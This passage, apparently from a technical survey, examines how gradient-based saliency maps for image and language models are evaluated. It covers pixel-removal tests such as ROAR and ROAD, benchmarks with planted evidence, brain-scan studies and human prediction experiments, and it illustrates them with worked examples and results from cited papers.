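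### An experiment to separate the explanations

Retraining a network can remove fluctuations, irrelevant features and reliance on fine detail at the same time, so a decisive experiment must keep the network fixed. Researchers could subtract the SmoothGrad map from the plain gradient to isolate the specks, then add increasing amounts of this difference to the photograph, from invisible to obvious, and record the score at each step. They could also replace the fine detail at the specks with detail from other photographs and measure accuracy over many images. As a control, they would replace the same amount of detail at randomly chosen pixels.

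| Cause of the specks | Score as the change grows | Accuracy after replacing the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless fluctuations | Soon stops following the gradient and moves very little | About the same as in the control |
| Irrelevant features | Keeps moving | About the same as in the control |
| Detail the network relies on | Keeps moving | Clearly lower than in the control |

Repeating the experiment on images with a random corner, and on images where a few scattered pixels determine the class, would show whether the experiment can recognise each case when the answer is known. The specks in one map may also have different causes. A network could respond to meaningless ripples in the sky and still need the fine texture of an animal's fur. Smoothing the whole map equally would remove both kinds of speck.

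## Does removing the highlighted pixels hurt the model?

If a map correctly marks the pixels a network relies on, removing them should hurt the network's performance. Several tests use this idea, but their results depend heavily on how researchers replace the removed pixels and whether they retrain the network. The best-known finding, now in some doubt, is that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperform the plain gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

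### Removing pixels from a fixed network

In the basic test, researchers rank an image's pixels by their values in the map. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with black or an average colour, record the class score, and repeat with more pixels. The faster the score falls, the better the map. This test uses only the order of the pixels, whereas Sensitivity-n also checks the size of each predicted fall.

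In the small network from the earlier sections, the score at (2, 1, 0) is 1 and the gradient is (2, −3, −1). If removing an input means setting it to zero, the test gives:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Score after each removal | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | x1, x3, x2 | −1, −1, 0 | 1.67 |
| Absolute gradient | x2, x1, x3 | 4, 0, 0 | −0.33 |

The absolute ranking does badly because it puts x2 first, and removing x2 raises the score. However, the score is more sensitive to x2 than to any other input.

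A more serious problem is that an image with holes is unlike the network's training images. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of holes, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still in the photographs, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on images with holes. A falling score may therefore mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the altered image was too different from the training images.

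Srinivas and Fleuret ran into this problem with VGG-16. Removing random pixels changed its output about as much as removing the pixels that several explanation methods ranked highest. They therefore removed each map's lowest-ranked pixels first and looked for the map whose removals changed the output least. This reduces the problem, but the images still have missing pixels, and the test now measures how well a map identifies unimportant pixels.

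Both versions are still in use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes up to 90% of the pixels, starting with the least relevant, to compare methods, including gradient times input and SmoothGrad. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports scores for deleting and for restoring the highlighted pixels, but warns that these scores rely on kinds of input the model was not trained on.

### Removing pixels and retraining

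Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

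They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until the useless inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

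For the main experiment they used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither control uses the network, so any useful map should beat both. With 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

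| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did worse than random pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. The pattern on ImageNet was similar, with 66.75% for the plain gradient and 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared, compared with 63.53% for random pixels. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods were worse than random at every level of removal, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation slightly beat random pixels at 10% removal on all three datasets.

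The poor results are partly due to ranking pixels from the most positive gradient value to the most negative, which meant that pixels with strongly negative gradients were removed last. On Birdsnap, the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest were enough for 65.02% accuracy, and the 10% it ranked highest were enough for 64.64%. A ranking that leaves either group until last will score badly in ROAR, however well it identifies the other. Most published heatmaps show absolute values, so this result is weak evidence about them.

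Squaring a single gradient before ranking the pixels removes its sign. This improved all the basic methods, but only to slightly better than random. It helped guided backpropagation in particular, lowering accuracy at 90% removal by a further 8.43 percentage points. Averaging squared guided backpropagation maps over noisy copies of the image lowered accuracy by more than 50 points on every dataset, so squaring alone accounts for about a sixth of that drop.

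Hooker and colleagues do not explain the rest of the gain, but they note that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a network recognises a bird species only by its beak, although the wings would identify it equally well. An accurate map marks the beak. Once the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores poorly. A map that covers the whole bird scores better, although the original network did not use most of what it marks.

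Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information has been removed, so they test several levels of removal. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is less certain than it sounds, because accuracy falls whenever the images lose information about the label, whether or not the original network used it. Srinivas and Fleuret add that retraining can teach a network to use parts of the image it had previously ignored, and even the positions of the missing pixels.

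Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran ROAR on Birdsnap and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Gradient times input, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients all did poorly. Objects were still recognisable even with the highest-ranked half of the pixels removed. Their own fine-grained method did not beat the coarse maps of Grad-CAM, but a smoother version of their method did. They suggest that a grainy map leaves parts of each feature visible between the holes, while a smooth map covers the feature completely.

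### A bias towards blurry maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows how much the shape of the removed area matters. It compares two ways of removing pixels from images in CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. Both use no information from any network. One removes randomly scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle at a random position.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random block |
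|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so when scattered pixels are removed, the pixels around them still show most of what was there. Removing a block of pixels removes those neighbours too.

Song and colleagues then blurred real maps before running ROAR. The blur used only the map, without the photograph or the network, so it could not add information about the network, according to a theorem in information theory called the data processing inequality. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some changes were small.

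They also give an example in which a map loses all its information about the model and still gets a better score. Each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. The map marks the first pixel for one model and the second pixel for another. If the two models are equally common, removing the marked pixel destroys the label information half the time. If the map instead marks the first pixel for both models, removing the marked pixel always destroys the label information. The score improves, even though the map is now the same for both models and so reveals nothing about either.

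Among unblurred maps, smoothness closely predicted the ROAR score. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. At each level of pixel removal, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy between maps.

The blurring experiment is not conclusive by itself, because a blurred map might really rank the regions of an image better. Blurring can make the existing information easier to use even though it cannot add any, just as an average of noisy measurements can be more accurate than any one of them. The comparison of random pixels with random blocks is stronger evidence, because neither contains any information about a network.

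This weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared. On Birdsnap, with 90% of the pixels removed, it left accuracy 26 points lower than removing random pixels did. On CUB-200, removing a randomly placed block left accuracy 57 points lower than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared tends to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed area could account for its whole advantage.

That probably doesn't account for all of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage. At 10% removal, SmoothGrad-Squared beat random pixels by 17 points on Birdsnap, while the block beat them by only 10 on CUB-200. This suggests that SmoothGrad-Squared's highlights also fall in useful places. But the two experiments used different photographs and training, and on ImageNet the advantage at 10% was only about 3 points.

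A better control would be to keep each SmoothGrad-Squared mask's shape but shift it by a random distance, wrapping it around the edges of the photograph, and then retrain. If accuracy fell almost as far as with the original masks, shape would explain most of the result. Until someone runs such a control, ROAR is weak evidence that SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad describes a network better than the plain gradient does.

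### ROAD

The pattern of holes can also reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the hole appears on the same side. A retrained network can predict the label from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain no pixel values. For one method, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

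Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels from their exact averages.

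With this fill, Rong and colleagues found that methods ranked much the same with and without retraining, with rank correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds. Without retraining, the new fill also raised the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders to 0.58, from 0.01 with a fixed colour.

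The new fill also changed the verdict on SmoothGrad. These are the rankings for four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, with the most important pixels removed first and the network retrained:

| Fill | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | No noise added | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
| Neighbour average plus noise | SmoothGrad | No noise added | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

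SmoothGrad moved from worst to best in the ranking. Even when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did not beat the version without noise, so Hooker and colleagues' main finding did not hold for these small photographs. The results varied with the underlying method, though, and SmoothGrad-Squared was among the best when applied to guided backpropagation. On the larger Food-101 photographs, the new fill made the two removal orders agree slightly less when Rong and colleagues did not retrain the model.

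ROAD still favours blurry maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, a Gaussian blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD hides the outline of the holes, but the map still determines which pixels are removed. The way ROAD fills holes may even put grainy maps at a disadvantage, because neighbouring pixels can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly but give only a blurry estimate of a large hole.

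The fill also relies on neighbouring inputs being similar, so ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. ROAD remains popular for images; *H-Sets* (2026), for example, uses it because ordinary deletion creates artefacts and ROAR requires compute-intensive retraining.

### How the fill changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the fill can matter in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They tested explanations of a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches. They removed patches in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process, so a lower average means a better explanation.

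They compared several ways of removing a patch. One was to paint it black, using a value far below any in the scans. Another was attention masking, which leaves the image unaltered but prevents the rest of the transformer from using the patch.

| Ranking of patches | Black fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
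| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black fill, every method scored about the same as random patches, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all three scored clearly better than random patches. Someone who had used only black fill might have concluded that none of the explanations worked.

Poolpol and colleagues also report that the order of the top two methods depended on the fill, but this is less convincing because the differences between the two were well within the margin of error. They tested only one network, which was right for only 57% of the test scans, and did not test the plain gradient or its three common corrections. But painting over pixels is also the usual way to test gradient maps, so the warning applies to them too.

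### Equal scores for different explanations

Methods can also get the same removal score while giving quite different explanations. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time, from information such as vehicle capacity, distances and the times when customers accept deliveries. Afifi explained the networks' choices with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

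To test the explanations, Afifi altered the data of the customer that each method ranked highest and checked whether the network chose a different next stop. With the plain gradient, the choice changed in 46% to 52% of the steps, depending on the network. Averaged over six networks, the three methods scored within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yet the explanations differed on what drove the decisions. For the networks with the simplest design, the plain gradient gave about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. Afifi concludes that equally faithful explanations can attribute decisions to different factors.

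The test may have been too coarse to tell the methods apart. It altered all the facts about a customer at once, but the methods disagreed about which of those facts mattered. Two methods could select the same customer based on different facts and get identical scores. Finding out which was right would require changing the time windows and the demands separately. Similarly, covering an animal's head in a photograph cannot show whether the network relied on its colour or its outline.

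### What a removal score can and cannot show

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests of faithfulness disagree because each tests a different claim about how an input matters. Removing the input tests whether the score depends on it, while removing everything else tests whether the input is enough to support the score by itself.

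For example, a model that computes min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.5x3 has a score of 1.5 when all three inputs equal 1. One explanation highlights x1 and another highlights x3.

| Highlighted input | Score after removing it | Score after removing everything else |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing x1 has no effect, because x2 can replace it, so the removal test correctly ranks x3 above x1. The other test ranks x1 above x3, also correctly, because x1 alone supports more of the score than x3 alone.

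Hooker and colleagues found something similar. SmoothGrad did worse than SmoothGrad-Squared when they removed the highlighted pixels, but better when they kept only the top 10% of pixels in the Birdsnap photographs and retrained. Accuracy in the second test was 65% with SmoothGrad, 55% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 37% with random pixels. They thought this version of the test was poor at telling methods apart, but the gaps on Birdsnap were large. The leak through the shape of the holes may have helped SmoothGrad here and may have hurt it in the removal test.

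A removal test is also a poor test of the plain gradient, because replacing a pixel with grey or black is usually a large change. In the example above, the plain gradient is (0, 0, 0.5), which correctly gives the effect of a slight change to any of the inputs. A more suitable test is infidelity, which measures the difference between the score changes a map predicts and the actual ones. The plain gradient does almost perfectly by definition when the input changes are small enough, but it may do badly when they are as large as a removal. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a test according to what the user is supposed to learn from the explanation.

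If the network isn't retrained, a good removal score shows that replacing the highlighted pixels with a particular fill changes this network's output. If it is retrained, the score shows that the remaining pixels contain less information about the label, which depends partly on the photographs themselves. Neither score shows that the signs or sizes of the values in the map are right. The score is evidence that a map has found the pixels the network uses only if it also beats the score for randomly placed masks of the same size and smoothness, since randomly scattered pixels are too easy to beat. Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting each map's total variation next to its score, so readers can see how much of a method's lead might come from blur.

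## Do the maps point to evidence known in advance?

Researchers can check a map directly if they know which parts of the input the network uses. They usually arrange this by training a network on images they have made so that only certain parts reveal the label. No correction does best in every such test. For example, SmoothGrad did very well on brain scans, but the plain gradient gave fewer false alarms when researchers pasted objects onto scenes.

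These tests share a weakness because the network may use only some of the planted evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on just two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the small shapes, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the large ones. Anyone who assumed the network used both shapes would have penalised an accurate map for leaving out the large shape.

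### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing every weight themselves. One of their networks counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Only white pixels add to the count, so the researchers require a map to mark all the white pixels and no others.

Guided backpropagation found most of the white pixels but also marked nearby black pixels. It did better than Grad-CAM and occlusion, but worse than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Integrated Gradients, which were almost perfect.

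Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, gradient times input or SmoothGrad, but the counting step shows how the first two should perform. Suppose an image has four pixels, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the score is their sum. Raising any pixel raises the score at the same rate, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying by the input gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which marks exactly the white pixels. Methods that measure contribution compared with a black image therefore do well on the test, while the plain gradient would do badly even though it measures sensitivity correctly.

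Another of their networks counts the pixels of several colours and picks the most common one. To recognise a colour, it uses units whose output peaks at one exact value and falls off equally on both sides. The gradient is undefined at the peak, so the software uses the slope on one side. SmoothGrad would average the slopes on both sides, which cancel, so it would give about zero to the pixels the network counts. Trained networks are unlikely to depend on such narrow peaks, so this failure would be weak evidence about SmoothGrad's maps of ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

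They also used the colour network to check removal tests. They added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour the network was not built for, much as a trained network may respond to blacked-out patches in a photograph. They then ranked eight explanation methods by a deletion test and by the known evidence. They report that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with the extra channels and 0.61 without them. Their published rankings imply −0.19 and 0.67, so the extra channels may distort the deletion test more than they report. However, the two comparisons also used different versions of the known evidence.

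### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object appearing in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and assumed only that the object matters more to the first network than to the second.

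Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Yang and Kim then ran three tests, using only the positive values in each map:

- They compared the two networks' maps of the same image. The object should get more credit in the object network's map. Grad-CAM separated the networks best among the heatmap methods, followed by SmoothGrad, which improved on the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation kept showing the edges of a dog even in networks for which the dog was uninformative.
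- They compared the scene network's maps with and without the object. The object should get less credit than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were right most often.
- They adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of the network's scores. The credit for that area should then stay about the same. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the area much more credit in over 80% of the images.

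Yang and Kim conclude that the last result casts doubt on multiplying maps by the input, but their test is not quite fair to gradient times input. A dog can leave the score unchanged if some of its pixels raise the score and others lower it. Suppose the score is 1 + x1 − x2 and the dog changes both inputs from 0 to 5. The score stays at 1, while the products change from (0, 0) to (5, −5). The products are correct because the two contributions cancel, but dropping negative values leaves only the 5. The plain gradient is (1, −1) both times, so it passes the test.

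### Blocks that carry no information

The plain gradient did badly in a test by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, 2021). Each image had two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other a fixed pattern of lines that revealed nothing about the label. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the plain gradient highlighted both blocks.

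When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that always had the digit on top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They call the original problem feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

For example, suppose the evidence is a 1 or a −1 that can appear in either of two inputs, and the other input is 0. The score x1 + x2 always has the right sign. For the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), although only x1 contains evidence. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. For their simplified data, one optimal classifier has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the evidence can appear and zero everywhere else.

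The gradient correctly measures sensitivity but is misleading as a map of contribution. Gradient times input gives (1, 0), which is correct here, but in the real test the irrelevant block is not blank, so multiplying by the input would not necessarily remove it. Leakage also doesn't spoil every map of this kind. When Yona and Greenfeld put an informative photograph beside an irrelevant one, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation picked out the informative one.

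Shah and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did not have this problem, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. The same difference appeared on photographs. The researchers kept a fixed share of each image's pixels, with either the largest or the smallest gradients, and trained new networks on what was left. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever the share was below 40%. The researchers ranked pixels by absolute gradient, so the sign problem in Hooker and colleagues' experiment cannot explain this result. The shape of the remaining areas could still explain it, as in ROAR.

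### Brain scans with known targets

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks on about 45,000 brain scans. They chose what to predict so that the information came from a known region, which let them control where the evidence was without altering the images.

Their basic tasks use ten anatomical measurements, such as the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. The raw measurements were unsuitable because different parts of the brain vary together, so a network could, for example, estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Siegel and colleagues therefore predicted each measurement from the main patterns of variation in other regions and subtracted the prediction.

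To check the result, they trained networks on scans with the target region blanked out. The share of variation that the networks could explain fell from 88% to 3% for the caudate, and from 74% to zero for the pallidum, a neighbouring structure. For the brain stem, the networks could still explain 31%.

They also set three harder tasks. The first was to detect "artificial diseases", which they defined as a high value in one region combined with a low value in another. The second was to predict the total volume of white matter lesions, for which they had outlines of each person's lesions. The third was to predict age. Age has no exact target for the maps to match, so they compared the maps with 17 regions known to change with age.

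They scored the maps in three ways:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the target region.
- The true positive rate is how often the target is among the map's three highest-ranked regions.
- The false positive rate is how often the map strongly highlights something more than 2 cm from the target.

Before scoring, they took absolute values, blurred the maps slightly and kept only the top 1% of values. These are some of the results for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a common version of LRP that mostly passes back only positive contributions:

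| Target | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 99% | 40% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 86% | 22% |

Siegel and colleagues think Grad-CAM and LRP fail because researchers designed and tuned them for photographs. Grad-CAM's coarse grid suits large objects, though using finer grids from earlier layers did not fix the problem. The usual LRP rules give crisp outlines on photographs, but on brain scans they seem to favour high-contrast edges, such as those around the ventricles. Gradient times input, which is LRP in its most basic form, performed well without those rules.

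The study recommends SmoothGrad over gradient times input mainly because SmoothGrad doesn't need a baseline of zero. In a brain scan, zero means tissue outside the brain or a scanning fault, so it is a poor reference point for measuring contributions. This is a good practical reason to prefer SmoothGrad, but it is not evidence that SmoothGrad was more accurate. The study did not test the plain gradient, so it doesn't show that adding noise helped. The slight blur that Siegel and colleagues applied to every map might have been enough to make the plain gradient work too.

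They also count anything a map highlights far from the target as a mistake, but the network may need a distant region to make its prediction. Suppose the caudate's volume is a + g, where g depends on overall brain size and a is specific to the caudate, and another region's volume is g. The target, corrected for brain size, is a, and the best prediction is the caudate's volume minus the other region's. Blanking out the caudate would reduce accuracy to zero, as in their check, because the other region's volume alone gives no information about a. But the network still needs both regions, so an accurate map would mark both.

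Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may need this kind of context, but argue that maps for medical use should show the regions directly related to the target. A doctor may want that, but it is different from showing what the network uses. Researchers could find out how many of LRP's extra highlights are errors by altering those regions and checking whether the prediction changes. Grad-CAM's failures are more clearly errors, because the networks could not have made most of these predictions without the target region.

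### Why SmoothGrad does well on brain scans and badly in ROAR

SmoothGrad did worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. The measure, the data or the size of the target could explain the difference.

The measure probably explains much of the difference between the results. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive gradient to the most negative, while Siegel and colleagues used absolute values. ROAR also gives a map a lower score if other clues to the label remain after the pixels it ranks highest are removed. This would matter less for the brain scans, because most of the corrected measurements depend on information in only one region.

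Some evidence suggests that the ranking also depends on the data. Siegel and colleagues computed relevance mass accuracy for 7,769 ImageNet photographs, using outlines of the main object as the target. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad less well. However, they dropped negative values for the photographs instead of taking absolute values. This could hurt SmoothGrad in particular, because dark objects tend to produce negative gradients. An object's outline is also only a rough guide to what the network uses, because the network may rely on the background.

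Region size seems to matter less in the brain images, where SmoothGrad did well on both small and large regions. But objects in the photographs could fill up to half the image, which favours coarse maps, and the study did not vary size independently of other factors.

Running ROAR on the brain scans would help settle this. We already know that blanking out the right region makes most of the corrected measurements unpredictable, so blanking out the pixels that a good map ranks highest should do the same. Ranking the pixels with and without their signs would show how much of SmoothGrad's poor result comes from the ranking.

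### Do the maps help people predict a network's decisions?

An accurate map may still be useless to the person reading it. Bhusal and colleagues found that a cleaner map can make people trust a less accurate network.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran experiments with 1,150 online participants to measure understanding instead of trust. Participants first studied images together with the network's decisions and one kind of map. They then predicted the network's decisions on new images, without maps. One comparison group saw no maps in the first stage, and another saw maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network.

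In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, a network classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with maps divided by their accuracy after training without them, combined over three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

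| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas only | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad clearly helped people notice that the network was using the background. By the last session of the husky task, people shown SmoothGrad maps predicted 78.0% of the network's decisions correctly, compared with 73.3% for those shown plain gradient maps and 62.9% for those shown no maps. But SmoothGrad tied with the plain gradient on leaves and scored lower on ImageNet. Gradient times input never beat the plain gradient. The experiments did not include guided backpropagation.

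Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested. This is debatable, because Grad-CAM's simple average over the three tasks is 1.11 and SmoothGrad's is 1.09. Each group had only about 30 people, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Grad-CAM also did best in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu et al., 2021), which included the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

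None of the methods helped on the ImageNet task. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict when maps would be useful. Colin and colleagues predicted this better with measures of how complex a map is and how hard it is to tell which feature it points to. Someone who sees a bright patch over the snow behind a wolf can guess the network's rule, but a bright patch over an animal's head could refer to its colour, its texture or the shape of its ears.

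## Do the variants carry over to language models?

Researchers widely use gradient times input on language models, although it often needs a modified backward pass to work well. The ReLU masking rules do not apply as written, because most current language models use other activation functions. SmoothGrad is easy to apply, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it helps.

### One number per token

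A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The model first replaces each token it reads with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each score has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but not with respect to the tokens themselves, because a token can't change by a small amount. A map of the text needs a single number for each token. To get it, the user can take the length of the token's gradient, or multiply the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and add up the products.

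The two reductions can rank tokens differently, as in this example with embeddings of only two numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of the gradient | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 1 |

The gradient's length measures sensitivity. It is the largest change in the score, per unit of distance, that a small move of the embedding can cause, and it has no sign. The product of the gradient and the embedding measures contribution, by estimating how much the score would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. Here the score is more sensitive to A, but B contributes more to it. Neither number gives the effect of replacing one word with another. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two words' embeddings estimates that effect, but the estimate may be poor because the embeddings can be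 far apart.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested both reductions on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used two datasets, one for predicting the last word of a passage and one of translations from German. They replaced the embeddings of the 5%, 10% and 20% highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Their Semantic Scope is the plain gradient applied to text, measured as the length of the gradient of one token's logit.

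In these results, the gradient's length beat gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and lost in the other six. This is a decent result for the plain gradient, because the test should favour the product, which also uses zero as its baseline. Integrated Gradients was clearly better than the product in only one combination. With the smallest Gemma model on the last-word task, it scored 0.69, compared with 1.56 for the product and 0.42 for random tokens.

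Liu and colleagues also propose two methods that explain more than one token's logit. Fisher Scope explains the whole predicted distribution. It finds the direction in the model's final hidden state along which a small step changes the distribution most, then computes how strongly each token can move the state in that direction. Differentiating the KL divergence, the usual measure of change in the distribution, would not work because it has its minimum at the actual input, where its gradient is therefore zero. Temperature Scope computes how strongly each token can change the length of the final hidden state, which controls how confident the prediction is.

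Liu and colleagues report that the best of three Scopes significantly beat the best established method in 10 of 12 combinations. Choosing the best Scope afterwards gives the Scopes an advantage, but Fisher Scope alone had the better average in 11 of 12, by 1% to 7%. However, the maps have a known distortion in which some early tokens get high values. Liu and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text.

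Replacing embeddings with zeros has the same problem as cutting holes in photographs, since the model never saw such inputs in training. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens as a check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training a model on text with masked tokens, so that it learns a representation of "no information" at a position. This doesn't help explain a model that lacks such a token.

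### Why ReLU masking does not fit

Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at units that are inactive or receive a negative gradient. Many language models use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. At z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.24 and has a slope of −0.09, so the unit is neither active nor inactive.

The sign of the gradient also no longer shows whether a unit raises or lowers the score. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a negative gradient means the unit's activity lowers the score. But a SiLU's output can be negative, and when its gradient is negative too, the unit raises the score. One could adapt the rule by checking the sign of the output multiplied by the gradient, as RectGrad does, but much of the information in a language model passes through attention layers, which mix positive and negative values without ReLU or SiLU units.

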